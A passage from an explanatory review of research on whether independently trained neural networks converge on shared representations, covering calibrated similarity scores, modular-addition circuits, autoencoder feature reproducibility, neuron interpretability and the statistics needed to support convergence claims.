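| CKA (unbiased version) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
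| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The growth in global similarity largely disappears, while the growth in shared neighbours hardly changes. The correlation of 0.45 is a rough estimate because the pairs involve only 12 language models. The unbiased version of CKA already corrects for width, so its fall from 0.65 to −0.01 probably comes from the search over layers.

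After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both global and local measures of similarity, but most of the evidence that global similarity grows as models improve disappeared.

The finding also weakens the original paper less than it might seem, because Huh and colleagues based their main results on mKNN. Bangachev and colleagues note that the original paper reported only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA. A weak trend can still have a raw correlation of 0.86, since correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how steeply. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.84 for mKNN does not show how many neighbours the models share.

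Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships, which they present as a refinement and not a refutation. Two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can differ in geometry, as P and Q do. A comparison of video and language models gave the same pattern, although the growth in shared neighbours was clear only for the larger video models.

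Gröger and colleagues also concluded that models place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs, and it showed no significant similarity for most pairs of models. This test may be too narrow to settle the question. With its bandwidth of 0.1, two inputs at a distance of 1 have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰. If typical distances are around 1, the test treats nearly all inputs as unrelated to one another in both models. Raw scores would then be close to 1, as Gröger and colleagues found, and the test could detect little.

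### Shared links and unequal distances

mKNN is a local score that ignores distances. The global scores in the table all depend on distances or inner products. So when the first survives calibration and the others do not, the reason could be either the scale or the dependence on distance. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate the two by adding a global score that ignores distances.

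Their score uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. Unrelated models would share about two of 1,023 links by chance. You et al. applied the full calibration to the same 204 pairs of models. Every pair scored above chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size, much as mKNN did. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

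The tree is less global than this suggests, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. In the toy example, the trees of P and Q score 0.6 because they share three of their five links, but all three join nearest neighbours (apple and orange, car and lorry, cat and dog). The trees share neither of the two links that connect the groups. Across the real models, tree overlap and mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.968, as one would expect if they mostly measured the same thing. Counting only the links that do not join nearest neighbours would be a better test of global agreement.

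You and colleagues also tested distances directly. They kept the shared neighbours and shared links fixed, but gave each one a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

w = exp(−|ln D_X − ln D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models after scaling, and τ sets the tolerance. This τ is not the calibration threshold. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

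| Tolerance τ | mKNN score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The steep fall reflects the strictness of the test as well as disagreement between the models. Keeping 85.6 per cent at τ = 1 corresponds to distances that differ by roughly 17 per cent on average, which is not a large mismatch. But the match may not be impressive, because distances between near neighbours in a high-dimensional space tend to be similar anyway. The better evidence is that the growth with model size flattened as the tolerance shrank, both for neighbours and for tree links. The same happened with a different definition of distance and in a comparison of video and text models.

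Both papers find that agreement about which inputs belong together grows with scale after calibration, and that agreement about distances is much weaker. They disagree about whether to call the shared structure "local". Gröger and colleagues had no global score that ignored distances, so their results could not rule out shared global structure. The tree score is a first attempt at such a score, but it contains too many local links to show that the shared structure is global.

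### An explanation from shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues offer a reason why models might share neighbours without sharing distances. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents an object roughly as a sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes. In their version,

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes object X has, and it is the same for every model. M gives the strength of each attribute, A contains the attribute directions, and η is error. These three differ from model to model. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry.

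An apple and a cherry are both red and both fruits, while an apple and a red bus share only their colour. If a model gives every attribute a strength of 1 and the directions are perpendicular, the apple's similarity is 2 to the cherry and 1 to the bus. If another model gives "fruit" a strength of 2, the similarities are 5 and 1. The cherry is the apple's nearest neighbour in both models, but the ratio of the similarities is 2 in the first and 5 in the second.

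Bangachev and colleagues tested this on 30 representations from vision, language and combined models. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few learned directions. The resulting features usually shared more neighbours across models than the original activity did, especially between vision and language. Alignment between language models and text-embedding models was also lower for rarer words, falling roughly in line with 1/√frequency. Estimation error usually follows this pattern, doubling when the data are cut to a quarter. This suggests that some of the difference between models is noise from limited training data, which would shrink as the data grow.

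They dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the width effect. They argue that real activations are highly structured, so calculations with independent random numbers may not apply. In their view, extra width lets attribute directions be closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference between attributes and makes wide models genuinely more alike.

The objection applies to the formula for independent units, but not to the calibration. Shuffling keeps all the structure in the models' activations, so a genuine improvement from width should remain after calibration, but most of the trend in CKA disappeared. Perpendicular directions may still explain part of the remaining correlation of 0.45, and both effects could operate at once.

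The models in this study had at most 4 billion parameters, whereas Bangachev and colleagues put current frontier language models at more than a trillion. Gröger and colleagues used the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are also well behind the current frontier. If convergence continues with scale, the strongest evidence for it should come from larger models, which none of these studies included.

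### Whether training brings models together

Calibration tests whether two models' responses are related at all. It can't show that learning produced the relation, because even an untrained network preserves some of the similarities among its inputs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The models' average CKA with one another was higher with random weights (0.864) than after training (0.612).

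These are raw scores, and width affects them strongly. But the overlap in the five nearest neighbours also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435, where chance would give less than 0.01. Usama and Chang conclude that the models start out similar and training makes them less alike. When every model receives the same text, similarity between them may therefore come from the text rather than from training. This is less of a concern for images and captions, whose raw forms have little in common, so Huh and colleagues' comparison across the two is better evidence of learned similarity.

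Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* that training can also increase agreement between world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. They trained identical prediction networks on top of different fixed image encoders, in five simulated environments. After one pass through the training data, the prediction networks usually shared fewer neighbours than the encoders did. By the tenth pass, the overlap had often risen again. The networks had not generally become more like their own encoders, so the agreement was not simply inherited from them.

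One model did not become similar to the others. Its encoder was a ResNet, an older convolutional design, while the rest used transformers, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. But this model was also the weakest, succeeding in 26 per cent of trials in a pushing task, against 68 to 90 per cent for the others. Huh and colleagues expect weak models to differ from strong ones and from one another, so the exception is as consistent with their hypothesis as with an effect of architecture. Testing a convolutional encoder that performed as well as the transformers would distinguish the two explanations.

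### Shared information that may not affect the answer

Two models can have similar geometry and still compute their answers differently. Usama and Chang tested for this in the same language models. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer a problem correctly, and then applied the probe to a second model. It predicted the second model's successes and failures with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome, so only a little information transferred.

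Usama and Chang next removed the directions in activity that the probe relied on and checked whether the models' answers changed. In the first test, only 1.5 per cent of answers changed, but the test had little statistical power because only five of the 800 problems had been solved by all 14 models. When they included the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5 per cent of answers changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

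The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak. The probe beat guessing by only three percentage points, so the directions it found contain little information about correctness, and removing them was unlikely to change many answers. Those directions could also reflect how easy a question is, without being part of how the model works out the answer. The experiment does show that information can transfer between models without much effect on what they do, which is a good reason to test mechanism separately, but it doesn't show that the models reason differently.

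Other results from the study support the same conclusion, with similar caveats. CKA between models fell from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in later ones, which suggests that models process their input in more similar ways than they produce their output. A method for interpreting one model's late layers might therefore work poorly on another's.

Usama and Chang also report that models are more alike on problems most of them fail (CKA 0.897) than on problems most of them solve (0.830). With only about 200 problems in each group, uncalibrated scores this high could be largely due to chance, but the neighbour score differed in the same direction. The pattern was clear in science and truthfulness, almost absent in common sense, and reversed in mathematics. It is therefore not general, but it counts against the idea that similarity between models is a sign of correct understanding.

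### Whether agreement means agreement about reality

A separate objection concerns the word "reality". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores cannot establish what a model's internal states represent. They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a state occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might mean "dog", with the horse as a mistake, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse". Correlation alone can't show which meaning is right. If two models shared this pattern, their similarity score would be high in either case.

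Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what a state does within the system, especially how later processing uses it. If so, experiments that intervene on a model would be more informative than comparisons of activity. Landau and Keren accept a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical structure but this implies nothing about the nature of reality. That version is enough for most practical uses of convergence, including transferring interpretability findings from one model to another.

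*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that different kinds of model share structure but calls the Platonic interpretation "unmotivated". It objects that the underlying reality in Huh and colleagues' account consists of events, which are not representations, so a representation cannot converge to them. The original paper partly answers this by defining the endpoint as a representation of how events are distributed, which it specifies with the mutual-information formula. Whether trained models approach that table of similarities is an empirical question, and Bangachev and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do.

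Even if models share a statistical structure, it could come from their training data rather than from the world. Usama and Chang cite work in which overlapping data sets and tasks made models' representations more similar. The hexagonal units are an earlier example, since the different architectures that developed them shared a place-cell training target.

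## Which structures do independently trained networks develop reliably?

A similarity score for two whole models can't show which of their parts are similar. In small networks trained on simple tasks, researchers can compare the parts directly and repeat the training from many random seeds. They have found that some features recur in nearly every run and others change with the seed, and the same network often has both.

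### Edge filters in vision networks

The first layer of an image-recognition network consists of small filters that the network slides across the picture. After training, many of them resemble Gabor filters, which have a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the sides. Each of these responds to edges at a particular angle.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues ran an early test of whether independently trained networks develop the same units. They trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues then found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

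Among the 96 first-layer units, correlations between matches ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some units had near-copies in the other network and others had no counterpart. Average agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) summarizes the result as showing that networks reliably learn edge detectors but vary more in the units that respond to meaningful content.

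When Li and colleagues required one-to-one matches between the units of two networks, some matches became much worse. They suggest that networks may divide the same information among different numbers of units. If one network uses six units for human faces and another uses five, one unit has no match even though the two groups represent much the same thing. The networks then share the geometry of the group rather than the tuning of single units.

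Image models also provide some evidence of shared mechanisms in early vision. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) cites work that found curve detectors in the early layers of many image models and found that similar connections produce them.

The statistics of photographs probably explain the stripes. The similarity of two pixels depends mostly on the displacement between them, and the theory of hexagonal units showed that this kind of similarity favours waves. A filter that covers a small window can hold only a short piece of a wave. But the four networks had the same architecture and training images, so their agreement can't show how much each contributed.

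### Adding numbers on a clock face

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. Each network turned its two input numbers into learned vectors, called embeddings, and had to choose the right answer from the 59 possibilities.

Many trained networks place the embeddings on a circle, like the numbers on a clock. If 12 counts as 0, the number t lies at an angle of 30t degrees from the top and has the coordinates (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). This puts 10 at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 at (0, 1). The standard formulas for the sum of two angles A and B then give

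cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this point.

The correct answer, 1, has a score of 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, each score 0.87. With 59 numbers, the gap would be only 0.006. Networks widen this gap by using several circles with different step sizes and adding the scores from each. The table adds a second circle, on which each number lies 150 degrees after the previous one.

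| Candidate answer | 30° per number | 150° per number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows from 0.13 to 1. Researchers call this method a Fourier solution because it is built from sines and cosines. A circle's frequency is how many full turns it makes in one pass through the numbers, so these two circles have frequencies 1 and 5.

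Two networks that use different frequencies can add angles in the same way but have no nearest neighbours in common. The numbers closest to 0 are 1 and 11 on the first circle, and 5 and 7 on the second. If one network had only the first circle and the other had only the second, a score based on shared neighbours would be zero.

### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

The angle formulas require the network to multiply its inputs together. A transformer can do this with attention, which weights each input according to the others. Zhong and colleagues named this method the clock. They found that networks with fixed, uniform attention, which can't multiply this way, solved the task with a different method, which they named the pizza.

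A pizza network averages the two embeddings. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 modulo 12 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The network can then double the angle using absolute values, which ReLU units can compute.

This method works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is closer to the centre. The midpoint is 0.97 from the centre for 0 + 1, but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, it is exactly at the centre, so it can't be used to distinguish the answer 8 from the answer 10. Pizza networks compensate by using additional circles.

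Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to distinguish the methods. They measured how little a network's score for the correct answer depended on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no dependence. A typical pizza network had a value of 0.17 and a typical clock network 0.85. When they mixed learned attention with uniform attention in varying proportions, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the learned share rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The method a network learned therefore depended on settings unrelated to the task.

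Circular embeddings were not universal either. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly passed the test for them, and between 6 and 12 per cent of deeper ones did. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" and cites the paper by Zhong and colleagues as part of its evidence.

The test's strictness may explain part of the conflict, because each of the first four principal components must be an almost pure wave. If two circles have equal variance, the principal components can mix their frequencies, and a valid Fourier solution would then fail the test. Some of the representations that failed were three-dimensional Lissajous-like curves, which waves of different frequencies trace when plotted against one another. Others lay along a line, which is harder to explain by mixed frequencies.

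### Two accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations or shuffles, in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine operations from seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each. For shuffles of five objects, they also trained 50 networks that differed only in seed.

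They proposed that all of these networks use the same algorithm. It assigns each operation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation of the group. For a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm reduces to adding angles.

A group has several basic representations, and networks differed in which ones they used. For shuffles of five items, most networks learned a four-dimensional representation and a one-dimensional one that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even. Some also learned others, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

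Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on shuffles of five objects and 100 trained on shuffles of six. They agreed that the networks share a mechanism but described a different one, in which units track where individual objects go.

Suppose the first shuffle moves the object in place 5 to place j, and the second moves the object in place m to place 1. The combined shuffle moves an object from place 5 to place 1 only if j and m are equal. A unit can test this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracting the value for j from the value for m. If j and m are both 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the unit outputs 0. If j is 4 and m is 2, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the unit fires, which rules out the move. A ReLU unit also outputs 0 when the result is negative, so the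 network needs a second unit with the signs reversed.

The set of all shuffles that make a particular move is an example of a coset. Stander and colleagues found that most units had nearly constant input within each coset of some subgroup. They then tested the account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as the account predicts. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which does what both units in the example do together, made the networks' error even smaller. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not predict this last result, and they found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the odd-or-even case.

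Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account, because activity that follows cosets produces many of the same correlations. Both teams therefore had grounds for claiming that networks share a mechanism, but at least one team was wrong about what that mechanism was. The coset account is better supported because of the interventions.

### Whether the variants are one algorithm

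McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one sum with several smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, we can use just their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 after wrapping round. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so that is the answer. Two grid modules with different spacings locate an animal on a track in the same way.

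The networks do this only approximately. A unit with a given frequency is active for numbers that lie close together on its circle, so it narrows down the answer but doesn't determine an exact remainder. Combining several frequencies gives one answer a clearly higher score than the rest. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough for 59 numbers, and eight for 590, to give a 95 per cent chance that the right answer leads by at least a tenth of the maximum score. In the trained networks they studied, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of values.

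This prediction gives the account content, since a sufficiently vague description would fit any set of networks. But the account is incomplete. A network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learns all the available frequencies (29 when there are 59 numbers). Adding a second layer or learnable embeddings reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction between clocks and pizzas, concluding that true clocks do not occur naturally. They grouped a network's units by frequency and examined the shape that each group's input traces across all pairs of numbers. In a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, they found the same flat disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. A larger comparison covered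 703 networks for each of four architectures, according to the paper's appendix, and learned and uniform attention gave almost identical results.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network begin the computation in the same way, but it does not by itself explain why their outputs depend so differently on the distance between the inputs. The 703 runs used a single set of training settings for each architecture, so they measured variation between seeds, whereas Zhong and colleagues varied the width and the amount of attention.

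The fourth architecture is a clearer exception. It receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, and its units trace a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of shapes because the torus can be flattened into the disc. But a disc lacks the loops and cavity of a torus, so the two codes differ in topology. Whether the algorithm is universal depends on whether the disc counts as a simplified version of the torus.

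### Fixed points in recurrent networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found that mechanism varied less than geometry across the networks they trained. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 seeds.

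In one task, the network had three inputs that occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and it had to remember the latest pulse on each, which gives eight possible combinations. To see how the networks did this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that don't change when no new pulse arrives. A stable fixed point pulls nearby states towards it, so it can serve as a memory. If a fixed point is unstable, a small push in at least one direction makes the network move away from it.

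In a representative network, the eight memories were stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the activity to the correct corner after a new pulse. If a network stored each of the three values independently, with two stable states and an unstable one between them, it would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, 8 of them stable.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues mapped which fixed points led to which others in each network, and found that the maps were very similar across architectures and nonlinearities. The geometry of the networks' activity, however, clustered by architecture and nonlinearity. Some untrained networks were more similar in geometry to trained networks of the same type than trained networks of different types were to each other. A geometric similarity score can therefore reflect a network's architecture more than what it has learned.

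Before comparing the maps, the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. This makes the agreement look slightly stronger than it is, but the discarded networks made up less than 10 per cent of the total. The second task, producing a wave of a requested frequency, gave a similar result. For each requested frequency, a network's activity traced a loop around a single fixed point, and architectures differed only slightly.

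### Two autoencoders, one model

Nobody knows the correct algorithm for most of what a language model does, so researchers first need a way to divide its activity into parts. Many use sparse autoencoders and call the directions these learn "features". If these features were the model's own building blocks, two autoencoders trained on the same model should learn the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the autoencoder's seed. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. They saw the same problem in three language models and several autoencoder designs. An older design that penalises total activity was more stable across seeds than TopK, a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active. *Diminishing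 Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a similar warning in its subtitle, that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

The language model was identical in both runs, so the disagreement comes from the method. Two autoencoders trained on a single model share only 30 per cent of their features, so an overlap of 25 per cent between autoencoders trained on two different models would be close to the most that the method could detect. It would not show that the models have little in common.

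Two autoencoders could learn different features that describe the same model equally well. Suppose a model represents the hours of the day as a circle, and an autoencoder has four features to cover it. One run might place them at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Both sets cover the circle equally well, but no feature in one has a close match in the other. Counting matched features would miss the circle that both sets represent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features it uses.

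### Single neurons reconsidered

Sparse autoencoders became popular because the model's own units, called neurons, seemed too confusing to study. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads the concepts over shared neurons in an essentially arbitrary way.

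Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. The essay returns to InceptionV1, the image model in which many of the standard examples were found, and attributes the misreading to flaws in the model's architecture and weak interpretability tools. When the model was given later architectural improvements but kept the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

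Other recent studies suggest the same for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

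*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

The number of neurons a researcher must follow at once is less settled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model. In that model, keeping only the most active 7.8 per cent of neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by just 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the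 same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A complete account of what a larger model does with a single word therefore involves more neurons, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

One clear advantage of using neurons to test convergence is that they are part of the model, so researchers don't have to train a second network whose seed affects the result. But a neuron can be easy to interpret without having a counterpart in another model. For example, every neuron in a modular-addition network might be a clean wave, yet a network trained from another seed might use none of the same frequencies. The evidence that neurons are interpretable comes from single models. To show that they recur, researchers would have to match neurons between separately trained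 language models, as Li and colleagues did for image networks.

### Symmetry and the number of alternatives

One explanation for these results is that a structure recurs when the symmetry of the task or the statistics of the data leave few alternatives. The memory task fits this explanation well, because a network that has to hold eight combinations indefinitely needs eight lasting states, and stable fixed points are the simplest way to provide them. The task does not determine the shape of the activity around those points, and that shape varied with architecture.

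Modular addition with a prime number of values also fits, and shows why some features vary between networks. Its symmetry makes waves a natural solution, but it also makes all frequencies equally good. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero constant, the sums remain correct, but a circle of one frequency becomes a circle of another. Only chance in the starting weights or training data can determine which frequencies a network learns.

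When the number of values is not prime, some frequencies have special properties, so the explanation predicts that networks should no longer choose frequencies arbitrarily. With 66 values, McCracken and colleagues found that every architecture favoured frequencies that divide 66 evenly. They had expected networks to use exact remainders wherever possible, but many learned only one frequency that divides 66, alongside several that don't.

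Adding b to a on a clock is the same as moving b steps round a ring, so networks that do this addition can be compared with networks that path-integrate. The adding networks have a separate output for each possible answer, which amounts to having one very narrow place cell at each point of the ring. The similarity between two targets then depends only on the displacement between them, as the theory of hexagonal units requires. In a path-integrating network, the experimenter chooses the targets, and coordinates don't have this property. A symmetric task therefore doesn't meet the theory's requirement if the targets lack that symmetry.

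Symmetry explains other results less well. Zhong and colleagues trained all their networks on the same symmetric task, yet many failed the test for circles, and those that passed used different methods. Symmetry also determines which representations exist, but not which of them a network will learn. In the group experiments, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks tended to learn one four-dimensional representation rather than another that would have performed better with weights of the same total size.

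The explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, since one can always say that a recurring structure had few alternatives. A fairer test would be to predict what happens when the constraints change. In modular addition, for example, an experimenter could give partial credit for answers close to the right one. The targets would then resemble broad place cells, whose power is concentrated at low frequencies, so separately trained networks should become more likely to use the same frequencies.

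## What should be shown before claiming that models share a representation?

The two accounts of how networks learn group operations, one based on matrices and the other on cosets, both passed peer review. A third study, by Wu and colleagues, found that each was partly correct but that differences in method made them hard to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* and argue that interpretability researchers need a shared way to check such claims.

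There is no agreed standard yet. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, reports that researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. The evidence on hexagonal units and large models suggests eight checks for a convergence claim.

1. State the level of the claim.
2. Report the number of training runs and how many showed the structure.
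3. Vary the architecture, loss, target and seed one at a time.
4. Check whether the target already contains the structure.
5. Compare scores with a null distribution that suits the measure.
6. Fix thresholds in advance.
7. Intervene to test whether the network uses the structure.
8. Make a prediction that played no part in building the model.

### What the models are supposed to share

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which two language models could have "the same" component. The components could do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, be at the same depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight or activity space.

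Trott then studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads attend mainly to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. In nine training runs at each of four model sizes, strong heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 training steps. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 per cent of the variation in the heads' strength. The layers in which they appeared varied much more, so the evidence for consistent timing is stronger than the evidence for consistent position. Trott adds that attention patterns alone do not establish what a head does.

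The table below lists the evidence needed for each kind of claim. These requirements are inferred from cases in which networks agreed in one respect and differed in another, and no field has adopted them as a standard.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Networks have units with the same tuning | One-to-one matches or pattern scores above a suitable null, in a stated share of runs | Maps of the best few units |
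| Networks place the same inputs close together | More shared neighbours than with shuffled inputs, and more than in untrained networks | A high raw score |
| Networks share a geometry | Agreement on distances, with the same two comparisons | Shared neighbours |
| Networks share a topology | The same loops and cavities in each network, and none in noise | A plot that looks like a ring or torus |
| Networks share a mechanism | Interventions that change each network's behaviour as the mechanism predicts | Shared geometry, or a probe that transfers |
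| The task causes the agreement | A structure that survives changes of target and architecture, and weakens without the task | Many seeds with one target |

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose that several runs differ only in seed, and each one either shows the structure or does not. The exact 95 per cent (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with the number of runs that show it. If the true rate were at the lower end of the range, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of getting at least this many successes, and if it were at the upper end, a 2.5 per cent chance of getting this many or fewer.

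If all three of three runs succeed, the lower end is the rate p for which p³ = 0.025, which is 29 per cent. If one of three succeeds, the two ends come from

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p = 0.8 per cent

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.025, so p = 91 per cent

| Successes | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 to 71% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.8 to 91% |
| 3 of 3 | 29 to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48 to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69 to 100% |
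| 20 of 20 | 83 to 100% |
| 36 of 36 | 90 to 100% |
| 72 of 72 | 95 to 100% |

If "almost always" means more than 90 per cent of runs, supporting the claim requires 36 successes in 36 runs, or 53 in 54 if one run fails. Supporting a rate above 95 per cent requires 72 successes without a failure, and above 99 per cent requires 368.

These intervals assume that the researcher chose the setting before seeing the results. Schaeffer and colleagues found the one successful network with a difference-of-Gaussians target by searching 1,086 runs, so it does not meet this condition. Leaving out that run, because it drew attention to the setting, gives 0 successes in 2, which is compatible with any success rate up to 84 per cent. New seeds at the same setting would be much more informative. If 20 new runs all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 17 per cent.

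A few runs can be more informative if researchers report a number for each run instead of a pass or fail. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from training first on artificial sequences, such as strings of matching brackets. Most of its results come from single runs, but it used three seeds for the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions, a model with 3 billion parameters. The bracket training raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. If the variation between seeds is roughly normal, the 95 per cent interval for the average gain is 1.5 to 2.1 points. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the same seeds, so even its direction is uncertain.

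This method works poorly when a structure is all-or-nothing. Three similar measurements cannot rule out a fourth seed that fails completely.

### Changing one thing at a time

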